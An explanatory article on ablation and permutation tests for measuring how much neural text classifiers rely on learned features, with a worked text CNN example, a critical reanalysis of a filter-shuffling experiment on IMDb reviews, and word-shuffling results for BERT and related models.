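# Ablation and permutation tests for reliance on learned features in neural text classifiers

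## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on a learned feature?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review or a topic to a news story. A neural text classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until most of the labels come out right. The trained network computes many intermediate quantities from its input that nobody designed, and it can use them in later calculations. Each of these quantities is a learned feature. Ablation and permutation tests check whether the network's accuracy depends on such a feature. The experimenter disables or scrambles the feature, runs the classifier on the test texts again and counts how many more it gets wrong.

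Such a test is usually easy to run, but interpreting the count is harder, and it helps to consider a specific network.

### One review through a text CNN

A text CNN (convolutional neural network) slides learned filters over the word vectors of a text and classifies the text from the filters' scores. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) popularised a version with a single layer of filters, 100 each for runs of three, four and five words. It improved on the best published results in four of seven benchmark tasks. Researchers now also apply ablation to large language models, but the text CNN is small enough to follow by hand.

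In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained a convolutional network with only ten filters, each three words wide, on reviews of electronic products. One review begins with "my" and a word outside the network's vocabulary, then continues "fits perfectly . very well made . nice looking and offers good protection". The full stops count as words. The network labels the review positive in four steps.

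First it looks up a word vector for each word, a list of $d$ numbers (50 in these experiments) that is similar for words with similar uses. It then joins the vectors of neighbouring words into runs:

$$\mathbf{u}_i=[\mathbf{w}_i;\dots;\mathbf{w}_{i+\ell-1}]$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word, $\ell$ is the number of words in a run, and the semicolons join vectors end to end. With $\ell=3$ and $d=50$, the run $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a list of 150 numbers. A text of $n$ words has $n-\ell+1$ runs, plus a few at the edges that include blank padding words.

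Next, every filter scores every run:

$$F_{ij}=\langle \mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{f}_j\rangle$$

The filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a list of learned weights as long as the run. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum $F_{ij}$ is the score of filter $j$ on run $i$. The first $d$ weights multiply only the entries for the first word of the run, the next $d$ only those for the second word, and so on. The filter therefore divides into slots, one per position, and its score is the sum of the slot scores. On the run ". very well", filter 1 gave 0.98 for the full stop, 2.17 for "very" and 2.63 for "well", for a total of 5.78.

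Slot scores can be negative too. In another network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on the same kind of review, one filter gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42. Put "not" in place of "surprisingly" and the middle slot goes from 4.32 to −3.40, which pulls the total down to 1.70. (Many networks also add a constant to all of a filter's scores, the bias. It shifts every run equally, so it has no effect on which run scores highest.)

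The third step is max-pooling, which keeps each filter's highest score and throws the others away:

$$p_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max_i F_{ij}\bigr)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The run ". very well" had the highest score for filter 1 of any run in the review, so $p_1=5.78$. This step reduces a review of any length to $m$ numbers, one for each filter.

Finally, a linear layer weighs up the pooled scores:

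$$\mathbf{o}=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p})$$

The list $\mathbf{p}$ holds the $m$ pooled scores. $\mathbf{W}$ is a table of learned weights with $c$ rows, one per class, and $m$ columns, one per filter. Multiplying the two gives each class a total, and softmax converts the totals into positive numbers $\mathbf{o}$ that add up to one. The label is the class with the largest number. A filter therefore counts towards whichever class has the largest weight in its column. Four of the ten filters counted towards "positive", and on this review those four had the highest pooled scores.

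The other six filters also had pooled scores, because max-pooling returns a number for every filter, even when no run of words matches it strongly. Filter 3, which counts towards "negative", scored highest on the unknown word followed by "fits perfectly", at only 0.92. Jacovi and colleagues call such a run accidental, since max-pooling keeps it only because no other run scored higher.

### Reliance as a drop in accuracy

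The trace shows only that filter 1 produced a high score and that the final layer received it, which does not establish that the network relied on filter 1. If the other three positive filters would have produced the same label without it, the network did not need filter 1 for this review, and perhaps not for any other.

Reliance is a claim about what would happen under a change. A trained network relies on a feature if its accuracy would fall were the feature to stop carrying information about the text. Let the test set contain $N$ texts, with $x_k$ the $k$-th text and $y_k$ its correct label. Write $\hat y(x_k)$ for the label from the intact network and $\hat y_{-j}(x_k)$ for the label after feature $j$ has lost its information. The accuracy drop, in percentage points, is

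$$\Delta_j=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_k)=y_k]-\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{-j}(x_k)=y_k]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If a network gets 870 of 1,000 reviews right before the change and 850 after it, the drop is 2 points.

This is a net figure. Twenty reviews may have changed from correctly to incorrectly classified, or fifty may have done so while thirty others changed the opposite way. It also misses any change in confidence too small to flip a label. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a finer measure for this kind of test, the relative change in the log-likelihood that the network gives to the correct label. Some of the values were negative, which means that erasing a word improved the network's prediction.

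*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a measure for input variables that is similar to the accuracy drop. It computes a fixed model's expected error twice, once on ordinary cases and once with the variable's value taken from a different, independently drawn case. The model's reliance on the variable is the second error divided by the first. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. The paper notes that the errors can also be subtracted, which gives the form used here. Taking the value from another case makes the variable useless for predicting the answer but keeps the usual spread of its values. A filter's pooled score can be replaced in the same way, though other replacements, such as zero, are common and can give different drops.

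So a drop is always specific to one network, one set of test texts and one way of removing the information. A filter that responds to "refund", like one in the electronics networks, might matter a good deal for reviews of gadgets and hardly at all for reviews of films. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung covers correlations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case. An ablation is on the middle rung. It supports a claim about the effect of one kind of edit over the inputs tested, but it does not show that the edited component is the only part of the network that performs the computation.

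### Necessary, sufficient, or merely useful

People who say that a feature "matters" to a classifier may mean that this network needs the feature, that the feature alone would be enough for this network, or that the feature holds information that some network could use, though not necessarily this one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines necessity and sufficiency strictly. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. For a classifier, both must be matters of degree, because accuracy rarely falls to zero. A network that puts every review in the same class is still right half the time if half the reviews are positive.

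A notation adapted from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, puts all three claims on one scale. They wrote it for input variables and prediction error; here it describes learned features and accuracy. Let $D$ be the set of all the features and $A_f(S)$ the accuracy of network $f$ when only the features in the set $S$ carry information about the text. Then:

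- the necessity of feature $j$ to this network is $A_f(D)-A_f(D\setminus\{j\})$, which is the accuracy drop again;
- its sufficiency is $A_f(\{j\})-A_f(\varnothing)$, the gain over a network with no information at all;
- its usefulness is $\max_g A_g(\{j\})-A_f(\varnothing)$, where $g$ ranges over every classifier that someone could build on the feature.

These properties don't always occur together. For example, a network with three filters might classify 90% of a balanced test set correctly. Filters A and B respond to the same phrases of praise, and either one is enough for the final layer to label a text positive. Filter C responds to complaints, but the final layer gives it the same weight for both classes, so its score never affects the label. Removing either A or B alone leaves accuracy at 90%, because the other filter is still there, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Filters A and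 B are therefore each sufficient but not necessary. Filter C is neither, yet a new classifier trained on its score alone might reach 80% accuracy.

A and B are redundant, meaning that they carry the same useful information. Redundancy is the standard reason for distrusting a small drop. As Covert and colleagues point out for input variables, two perfectly correlated features with a lot of predictive power would both look unimportant if removed one at a time. A large drop can also mislead, because if the label depends on two filters in combination, each may be necessary while neither is much use alone.

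To test for sufficiency, one takes an input that lacks the relevant information and gives the feature the value it has on an input with that information. In the electronics network, one would run a bland review, set filter 1's pooled score to 5.78 and check whether the label turns positive. Even if it did, the result would apply only to reviews like that one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, qualifies both kinds of evidence, stating that ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution" and that increasing a feature's value suggests sufficiency "in a context".

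A feature's usefulness to another network is the easiest of the three to mistake for reliance, because a researcher can demonstrate it without testing the original network's behaviour. The usual method is to train a second classifier on the original network's internal values. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, warn that the second classifier's success does not mean the original network uses the information. They cite a machine translation study in which a classifier could recover tense from the network's internal sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the right tense.

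A network can also rely heavily on a feature even when a network retrained without that feature would perform just as well. When Li and colleagues trained networks to label words by part of speech and similar properties, the 31st dimension of one widely used set of word vectors dominated almost every task. After they removed it and retrained, the 26th dimension took its place. When they removed both, the retrained networks performed as well as before. Fisher and colleagues explain that this sort of comparison cannot replace a test of reliance because it involves two fitted models and does not measure how much either one relies on the variable.

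### The tests and their name

The idea of ablation comes from biology. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. The computer scientist Allen Newell brought the word "ablation", from the Latin for "carried away", into AI in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition.

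*Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts that Gall, a contemporary of Flourens, objected to ablation because losing a function after an operation does not mean the removed part was solely responsible for it. Likewise, if a classifier loses a function when a filter is removed, that filter was not necessarily solely responsible for the function.

In machine learning, "ablation" now has two uses. Engineers often run an "ablation study" to justify a design by building the system with and without some module and reporting the difference. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) contrasts this with the neuroscience-inspired approach of damaging a network to learn how it works. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) took the second approach with image classifiers, setting the weights that feed a unit or filter to zero. (A unit is one number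 computed inside a network, such as a filter's pooled score.) *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data* (Marzban and Crick, 2020) combined damage with retraining. The researchers shuffled the first layer of filters in a trained text CNN, froze it, and trained the later layers from scratch. Others leave the weights alone and overwrite the values that a network computes as it runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual replacements, including zero, an average and the value from a different input.

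| What changes | How | Is the rest retrained? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a filter layer | Shuffled, or redrawn at random | Yes | Marzban and Crick |
| Weights feeding a unit or filter | Set to zero | No | Meyes and colleagues |
| Internal values | Replaced by zero, an average or another input's value | No | *Causal Abstraction* |
| Input words or word-vector dimensions | Erased | No | Li and colleagues |
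| Word-vector dimensions | Removed | Yes | Li and colleagues |
| Input variables | Shuffled across cases | No | Fisher and colleagues |

Filter shuffling rearranges the weights, so the network has new filters and applies the same ones to every text. Activation permutation keeps the trained filters but gives each text the score that a filter produced on another text. After filter shuffling, a pooled score still depends on the words of the review being classified and may still help classify it, whereas after activation permutation it depends on the words of a different review.

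## What happened when the filters of a sentiment classifier were shuffled?

Marzban and Crick of Oklahoma State University shuffled the filters of a text CNN in 2020 and published the final version of their paper in 2021. They wanted to know whether the first layer of a trained network is useful because of the weights it has learned or because of the order of those weights. They concluded that order accounts for about a third of the layer's contribution and the weights themselves for about two thirds. Both fractions come from just three accuracy figures and are less certain than they look.

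### Four networks with the same architecture

Marzban and Crick used about 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. They trained on 90% and tested on the other 10%, or about 5,000 reviews. They used NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit, a free software library) to split the reviews into words and remove punctuation, numbers, web formatting and stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "to"). They also dropped anything missing from an English dictionary, such as names and typing errors, which left a vocabulary of 23,363 words. They then made every review exactly 250 places long by cutting longer reviews and padding shorter ones with zeros. *Lex2Sent* (2022), which cleaned the same collection in a similar way, gives an average length of 120 words, so most reviews would have fitted without being cut.

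Before training the classifier, Marzban and Crick used the reviews to learn a vector of 100 numbers for each word with Word2Vec, which uses only which words occur near each other and ignores the labels. The vectors stayed fixed while the classifier trained so that they would not differ between runs.

The classifier is deeper than the one-layer text CNN described earlier. Its first layer has 32 filters, each five words wide. Each filter has five slots of 100 weights, so the layer has 16,000 weights plus 32 biases. Max-pooling here keeps the higher of every two neighbouring scores instead of one score for the whole review, so the later layers still receive rough information about where in the review a filter scored highly. A second layer of 16 filters combines five neighbouring pooled positions at a time, covering 14 words of the review. After another round of pooling, 944 numbers go into a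 layer of 128 units, and a final unit gives the label. For the basic model, all of these layers were trained together for five epochs (passes through the training reviews).

For two further networks, Marzban and Crick copied the trained first layer, shuffled it and froze it, so that training could no longer change it. They gave all the layers above it new random weights and trained those for five epochs. One network had its weights shuffled within each filter and the other had them shuffled across the whole set of filters. A fourth network had a frozen first layer of random weights that had never been trained. (A sentence in their methods section could suggest that the shuffling came after the retraining, but their account of the results puts the retraining last.)

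| First layer | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Lead over the next row (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the rest (basic model) | 93.24 | 83.19 | 1.82 |
| Copied, shuffled within filters, frozen | 90.18 | 81.37 | 2.92 |
| Copied, shuffled across filters, frozen | 87.64 | 78.45 | 10.52 |
| Random, frozen | 81.11 | 67.93 | 17.93 (over chance) |

The last column follows Marzban and Crick's table, where the figure 17.93 is easy to misread. The bottom row has no row after it, so they compared it with 50%, the accuracy of guessing on a balanced set. The 17.93 therefore measures how much the upper layers can achieve on top of a random first layer.

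A random filter still gives different scores to different words, and the layers above can learn to use those differences, so their claim that the random layer contributes nothing to the classification is too strong. If the first layer passed on no information about the review, accuracy would stay near 50%.

### One third order, two thirds values

Marzban and Crick took the distance between the basic model and the random first layer, 15.26 points, as the contribution of a trained first layer. They then divided it at the network with filters shuffled across the layer:

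$$\frac{83.19-78.45}{83.19-67.93}=\frac{4.74}{15.26}\approx 31\%,\qquad \frac{78.45-67.93}{83.19-67.93}=\frac{10.52}{15.26}\approx 69\%$$

The network lost 4.74 points when its weights were shuffled, and this loss counts as the value of their order. It still scored 10.52 points higher with the shuffled weights than with random ones, and this difference counts as the value of the weights themselves. Elsewhere, the paper gives the split as 30% for order and 70% for the weights.

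These are shares of the first layer's contribution, not of the network's accuracy. The basic model's accuracy is 33.19 points above chance, and 4.74 points is only 14% of that.

Marzban and Crick attribute the third to the order of the sequence in their filters, but it includes more than the effect of order. The network in which only the order inside each filter was changed lost 1.82 points, or 12% of the 15.26. That difference, about 91 reviews, may be only chance variation between training runs. The remaining 2.92 points of the third came from mixing weights between filters, which also breaks up the combinations that each filter had learned.

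The split also differs between the test and training reviews. On the training reviews, the gap between the basic model and the one with a random first layer is 12.13 points, and shuffling across filters accounts for 5.60 of them. By that measure, order would account for 46% of the layer's contribution and the weights for 54%, whereas order accounts for about a third on the test reviews. There is a reason to prefer the published test figures, because test accuracy is a better guide to how well a classifier works on new texts. But the split is not a fixed property of the filters, since it depends on which reviews are used.

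### The missing control

The shuffled networks also differed from the basic model in how they were trained. The basic model's first layer and upper layers trained together, so each could adjust to the other. In the shuffled networks, the first layer was frozen and the upper layers, which hold 123,665 of the network's 139,697 trainable weights, were retrained from random weights. Some of the 1.82- or 4.74-point loss may therefore come from freezing and retraining rather than from shuffling. Freezing an unshuffled copy of the first layer and retraining the rest would separate the two effects, but Marzban and Crick report no such run.

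Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, did run this control, on image classifiers. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 classes, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. Then they copied its first $n$ layers, froze them, and reset and retrained the layers above on the same photographs. With one or two layers frozen, the new network did as well as the original. With three to six frozen it did worse, and accuracy fell most at four and five. They attribute this drop to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

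The first-layer result is reassuring for Marzban and Crick, who froze that layer, but it is only an analogy. The image network had seven layers above the frozen one and trained for 450,000 steps, while the text CNN had one more layer of filters and two ordinary layers, and trained for five epochs.

It is possible to work out how much the missing figure matters. Let $c$ be the test accuracy with the first layer copied, frozen and left in order. The share due to order is then

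$$s(c)=\frac{c-78.45}{c-67.93}$$

If $c$ equals the basic model's 83.19, order's share is 31%, as published. If freezing and retraining alone brought accuracy down to 81.37, shuffling within filters would not have reduced it further, and order's share would fall to 22%. The control could also have done better than the basic model. Its first layer would have had five epochs of training before the upper layers began theirs, and with fewer weights to adjust, it might have overfitted less. The basic model scored 10 points higher on its training reviews than on the test reviews. At $c=85$, order's share would be 38%.

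The way Marzban and Crick chose the network's settings, such as the number and size of its filters, is another reason to be careful with the top row. They used random search and do not mention repeating it for the networks with frozen layers, so the settings may suit the basic model best. They also called the held-out 10% a "validation" set in their 2020 preprint, a name researchers normally use for data that help to choose settings, but a test set in the published version. If they used the same reviews to choose the settings and to test the network, 83.19 is probably a little too high.

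The other three networks can be compared without these problems, because all three had a frozen first layer and newly trained upper layers. The firmest result of the experiment is that the network with its first layer shuffled across filters scored 10.52 points higher than the one with a random first layer. Scrambled learned weights are therefore much more useful to a new classifier than random weights, but this doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on the order of its weights. Measuring that reliance would require shuffling the basic model's filters and testing it without retraining any layers.

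Even the 10.52 points may not be entirely due to what the weights had learned. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the trained weights, whereas the sizes of a random layer's weights depend on how the experimenter draws them. If the random weights were much smaller or larger than the trained ones, the upper layers might have worked less well with the random layer for that reason alone. Marzban and Crick do not report how they drew the random weights. A better comparison would use random weights with the same spread as the trained ones.

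### Whole slots or single numbers?

Marzban and Crick also don't make clear exactly what they shuffled. They describe moving "all 160" weights, which they count as 32 filters with five units each, but each unit has 100 weights. They may have moved whole units, keeping each unit's 100 weights together, or shuffled all 16,000 weights individually.

Whether a slot's weights move together or scatter makes a large difference, because the slot's response to a word depends on which weight multiplies which entry of the word's vector. If a slot that responds strongly to "excellent" moves as a block, it still responds to "excellent", but at another position in the run or in another filter. If its weights scatter, it responds to an arbitrary set of words.

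The count of 160 suggests that Marzban and Crick shuffled whole slots. They also clearly treat a slot as a single item in another analysis, where they pooled the word vectors with 160 vectors of 100 numbers from the filters and clustered them all. But their conclusion that little performance is lost "if the positions of each value are randomized" sounds more like they shuffled individual numbers.

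An experiment on image classifiers also suggests that Marzban and Crick shuffled whole slots rather than single numbers. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) paused training after 500 or 2,000 steps, shuffled individual weights and then resumed training. They used networks from which they had already removed many of the weights, because these show damage more clearly. Whether they shuffled within layers or across the whole network, the networks finished no better than if they had restarted from their original random weights. If Marzban and Crick had scattered single numbers across their first layer, accuracy would probably have been close to that of the random layer, but it was 10.52 points higher. This is only weak evidence because the two experiments differ in many ways, including that Frankle and colleagues shuffled every layer and froze none.

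Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling within filters did slightly less harm than shuffling within layers, but it also changed the weights less. The standard deviation of the change was 0.092 within filters and 0.143 within layers, and they suggest that this alone may explain the difference. Across all the disturbances they tried, larger changes generally went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.7. The same could be true of the text CNN. A random rearrangement leaves one slot in place on average, however many are shuffled. Shuffling five slots at a time would therefore leave about a fifth of the layer unmoved, while shuffling all 160 together would leave only one slot unmoved. Some of the 2.92-point difference between the two shuffled networks could reflect this larger disturbance.

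If the slots did move as blocks, a more exact statement of the finding than "values matter more than order" would be that new upper layers benefit a lot from slots that respond to the right words, and less from having those slots in their learned positions. The shorter version is misleading because its "values" include the order of the 100 numbers inside each slot, which stayed the same throughout and determines which words the slot responds to.

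The order of individual weights can matter a great deal. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) studies networks trained only by rearranging their initial weights, for example to fit a sine curve. Such a network has the same set of weight values before and after training, so everything it has learned is in their order.

### Reviews without "not"

Removing stop words could have made word order matter less than usual in this experiment, even before the filters were shuffled. The English stop-word list in NLTK's *Accessing Text Corpora and Lexical Resources* includes "no", "nor", "not", "but", "very" and "too". Marzban and Crick mention no exceptions, so they most likely deleted all of these. "This is not a good film" and "this is a very good film" would then both become "good film", although the two reviews may well have different labels.

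Other researchers have deliberately kept some stop words. *Lex2Sent* kept negations and intensifiers in the IMDb reviews when it applied NLTK's stop-word list. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) also took negation words off its stop-word list because the study needed them.

It is less certain whether negation in contractions was removed. NLTK's standard tokenizer splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", and Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, found that NLTK's stop-word list did not include "n't". But Marzban and Crick also removed words that were not in an English dictionary, so they probably removed "n't" anyway. "Never" is not on the printed stop-word list, so some negation would have remained.

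Negation is one of the clearest cases in which a sentiment classifier can use word order. In the electronics network described earlier, a filter's middle slot gave "not" a strongly negative score just before "good". Reviews with "not" removed contain no examples from which a filter could learn such a slot. Deleting stop-words also puts words side by side that were apart in the original. "The acting was not good but the story was very moving" becomes "acting good story moving", and five consecutive words may span a much longer stretch of the original review. NLTK's stop-word list removes over a quarter of the words in one collection of news stories.

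The older evidence on how much this lowers accuracy is mixed. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews, marked every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" counted as a different word. Leaving out the marks had a negligible effect, though on average a slightly harmful one. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* (2013) gained about 1% by also counting the negated form of each word as evidence for the opposite class. *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Reviews* (2020) found that its classifiers did worse without NLTK's stop-words, though that list includes many words that aren't negations.

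An effect of about one point would be small for most purposes, but it is more than half of the 1.82 points that Marzban and Crick measured for shuffling within filters. Keeping the negations might have raised the basic model's accuracy and made the learned order of the slots more useful, or it might have made little difference, because many reviews contain enough words of praise or complaint to settle the label whatever their order. The dissertation *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that stronger classifiers, built on the pretrained language model BERT, were also often insensitive to word order on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks.

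Nobody seems to have published a replication of the shuffling experiment on text, with or without negations. A replication would take little compute, since the network has fewer than 140,000 trainable weights. It could add a condition in which the first layer is frozen but not shuffled, move whole slots in one set of runs and single numbers in another, and repeat each shuffle many times.

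## Which property of a filter does each kind of shuffle test?

A filter's score on a run of words depends on which words each slot responds to, which slots share the filter, and the order of those slots. Different shuffles disrupt different combinations of these properties. From the second row of the table down, each shuffle destroys everything the one above it does, and more.

| What moves | What survives | What disappears |
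|---|---|---|
| Whole filters | Every filter as trained | Nothing, if the next layer's weights move to match |
| Slots within a filter | The words each slot responds to, and the filter it belongs to | The slot's position in the run |
| Slots across filters | The words each slot responds to | Also which slots work together |
| Single numbers | The set of weight values | Also the match between weights and word vectors |
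| Nothing (new random weights replace the old) | The size of the layer | Also the learned values |

### Whole filters

Filters have no natural order. Filter 1 comes first only because the network happens to store it first. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that puts the list of pooled scores $\mathbf{p}$ in a new order. Its transpose $\mathbf{P}^{\top}$ reorders the columns of the final layer's weights $\mathbf{W}$ in the same way, so

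$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{P}^{\top})(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{p})=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p}$$

Each score still meets its own weights, and the class totals don't change. Max-pooling and ReLU don't interfere, because they treat every filter separately.

Reordering the filters while leaving $\mathbf{W}$ unchanged can sharply reduce accuracy. If a network has one filter for praise and one for complaints, swapping them makes the final layer count praise as complaint and misclassify most reviews. Both filters still work exactly as before, so the drop comes entirely from the mismatch between the layers. This is a fixed-network test, which changes one component and leaves every other weight as it was.

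In a retrained test, the later layers train again after the change. They start from random weights drawn the same way for every filter, so no order of filters gives them an advantage. Individual runs may differ by chance, but average accuracy should stay the same. Marzban and Crick retrained their upper layers on the film reviews, so the losses they measured can't be due to the order of whole filters.

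### Slots and single numbers

Reordering the slots of a filter makes them score different words of the run.

Suppose a filter has two slots. Slot 1 scores "very" as +1 and "not" as −3, slot 2 scores "good" as +3, and every other score is 0. The text "very good ." has two runs. The first, "very good", scores 1 + 3 = 4, and the second, "good .", scores 0, so max-pooling keeps 4. In "not good .", the first run scores −3 + 3 = 0 and the second also scores 0, so max-pooling keeps 0.

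With the slots swapped, "very good" and "not good" both score 0, because each slot lines up with a word it doesn't respond to. But the run "good ." scores 3, because "good" lines up with the slot that responds to it.

| Text | Pooled score, learned order | Pooled score, slots swapped |
|---|---|---|
| "very good ." | 4 | 3 |
| "not good ." | 0 | 3 |

After the swap, the filter still finds the keyword but no longer detects the negation. Retraining can't recover the negation from this filter, because later layers receive a 3 for both texts. A filter with only one active slot would lose nothing from the swap, because max-pooling searches the whole text and the slot would still find its word, as long as there is blank padding at the ends.

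Moving slots across filters separates the two halves of the pattern. Suppose the slot for "very" and "not" lands in one filter, the slot for "good" lands in another, and the other slot in each filter scores everything 0. The "good" filter gives 3 for both texts. The other filter gives 1 for "very good ." and 0 for "not good .". The penalty of −3 disappears because max-pooling selects a run that scores 0 instead of the run with "not". A negative slot score has an effect only when it lowers a positive score in the same run. Later layers can still distinguish these two texts by the presence of "very", but "good but very slow" would produce the same two numbers as "very good".

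Marzban and Crick's network could have offset some of this damage, because its second layer can combine the outputs of different first-layer filters at positions a few words apart.

Scattering single numbers is more destructive, because it changes which words a slot responds to. For example, if "good" is the vector (1, 0) and "table" is (0, 1), a slot with weights (3, 0) scores "good" 3 and "table" 0. Swapping the two weights reverses the scores. Swapping the entries of every word vector as well would restore them, so the shuffle destroys the match between the weights and the vector entries. Redrawing the weights at random also discards the values themselves. A network with scattered weights is therefore a useful comparison for one with random weights, because any difference between them must come from the sizes and signs of the values.

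### What the slots of a trained filter do

Jacovi and colleagues found that the slots of a trained filter respond to different words, so swapping them can change the filter's score. In one of their networks for electronics reviews, the highest-scoring phrase for one filter was "still working perfect", with slot scores of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, a total of 6.42. The top words for the three slots individually were "saves", "delight" and "invaluable", which would score 9.0 together, but people don't write that phrase. Averaged over the network's filters, the best phrase found in real text scored about 30% less than the best possible combination of words.

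A filter can respond to several kinds of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues took the three-word sequences that scored above a filter's threshold, below which scores had little to do with the predicted label, and grouped them by the score from each word slot. For a filter trained on Yelp business reviews, 83% of the sequences fell into one group, with phrases like "was super intriguing" and scores that typically rose from the first slot to the third. The other 17% were phrases beginning "go wrong", with high scores in the first two slots and a low one in the third. "Go wrong" counts as praise here because Yelp reviewers mostly use it in "can't go wrong". Both patterns depend on the same three slots, so moving any one of them to another filter could damage both.

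The other reason is that some slots mainly rule words out. The filter that gave "is surprisingly good" such a high score penalises "not" in every slot (−2.60 in slot 1, −3.40 in slot 2 and −2.49 in slot 3), so shuffling disrupts it less than the invented filter above. Its third slot gives high scores to words of praise such as "pleased" and "satisfied". In four of the six possible orders, that slot ends up in the second or third position, and a "not" just before the word of praise still falls in a slot that penalises it. In the other two, that slot comes first, so the "not" falls outside the run.

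A shuffle can also make a filter's harmless quirks cause errors. Slot 1 of the "still working perfect" filter gives a score of 2.10 to "crt", a type of screen. Jacovi and colleagues regard such a score as essentially random, since "crt" rarely comes before other high-scoring words and so rarely survives max-pooling. After a shuffle, it may come before such words and survive.

These are examples from individual filters. Jacovi and colleagues don't count how many filters penalise negation, or how many reviews would change label if those filters stopped doing so. Their results show that slot order can matter, but they don't measure how much accuracy depends on it.

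### Shuffling the words instead

A simpler test shuffles the words of the test texts without changing the network. This is related to shuffling the filters' slots, because in a one-layer text CNN, reversing the slots of every filter has the same effect as running the original filters over the text backwards. But shuffling the words tests the whole network's reliance on word order, not just the first layer's.

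Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, applied this test to four classifiers: a one-layer text CNN; an LSTM, which reads a text word by word; ULMFiT, an LSTM first trained on general text; and BERT. The two tasks were SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and TREC-6, sorting questions by the kind of answer they require. For the sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence and counted how many sentences kept their label.

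| Classifier | Accuracy, SST-2 (%) | Accuracy, TREC-6 (%) | Correct labels kept, SST-2 (%) | Correct labels kept, TREC-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text CNN | 79.5 | 84.8 | 93.3 | 85.8 |
| LSTM | 80.3 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| ULMFiT | 85.8 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 71.2 |
| BERT | 92.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |

The more accurate classifiers were also more sensitive to word order. Multiplying accuracy by the share of labels kept gives the proportion of all test sentences that a classifier got right both before and after the shuffle. On SST-2, this proportion is about 74% for the text CNN and 77% for BERT, so most of BERT's 13-point lead disappears. On TREC-6, it is 73% for the text CNN and only 63% for BERT. Much of BERT's advantage over a simple network seems to depend on word order.

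Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, compared more tasks, using BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They also kept only correctly labelled examples and balanced the two classes, so that accuracy began at 100% and guessing would give 50%. If accuracy after the shuffle is $p$, their sensitivity score is

$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-50}$$

A score of 0 means shuffling made no difference, and 1 means it reduced the classifier to chance. Accuracy on SST-2 fell to 84.04%, which gives a score of 0.32. The score was 0.21 for QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, and 0.99 for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

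Shuffling a CoLA sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so a classifier that changes its answer to "unacceptable" is usually right. The test counts this as an error because it keeps the original label, so the CoLA result is less of a failure than it looks. In sentiment classification, the original label often still fits after shuffling. For example, most people would still take the shuffled sentence "the film thrilling performances are 's" as praise.

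### Is it the network or the task?

A classifier may keep its labels after a shuffle because it can't use word order, or because it can but rarely needs to when the words alone settle most of the answers. Taware and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding shuffled sentences to the training data as an extra class. BERT then recognised 97.96% of the shuffled SST-2 sentences, compared with 61.28% for the text CNN and 33.06% for the LSTM. BERT could therefore learn to detect scrambled order almost perfectly, even though it kept 83% of its correct labels on shuffled sentences when trained on the ordinary sentiment task.

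Pham and colleagues made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to spot sentences with two words swapped. After further training on SST-2, it kept only 76.97% of its correct labels under shuffling, down from 84.26% without the extra step. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed, from 94.50% to an average of 94.22%. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one text implies another, the same extra step raised average accuracy from 72.20% to 73.21%. The accuracy differences are small, but they suggest that greater sensitivity to word order did little for sentiment classification.

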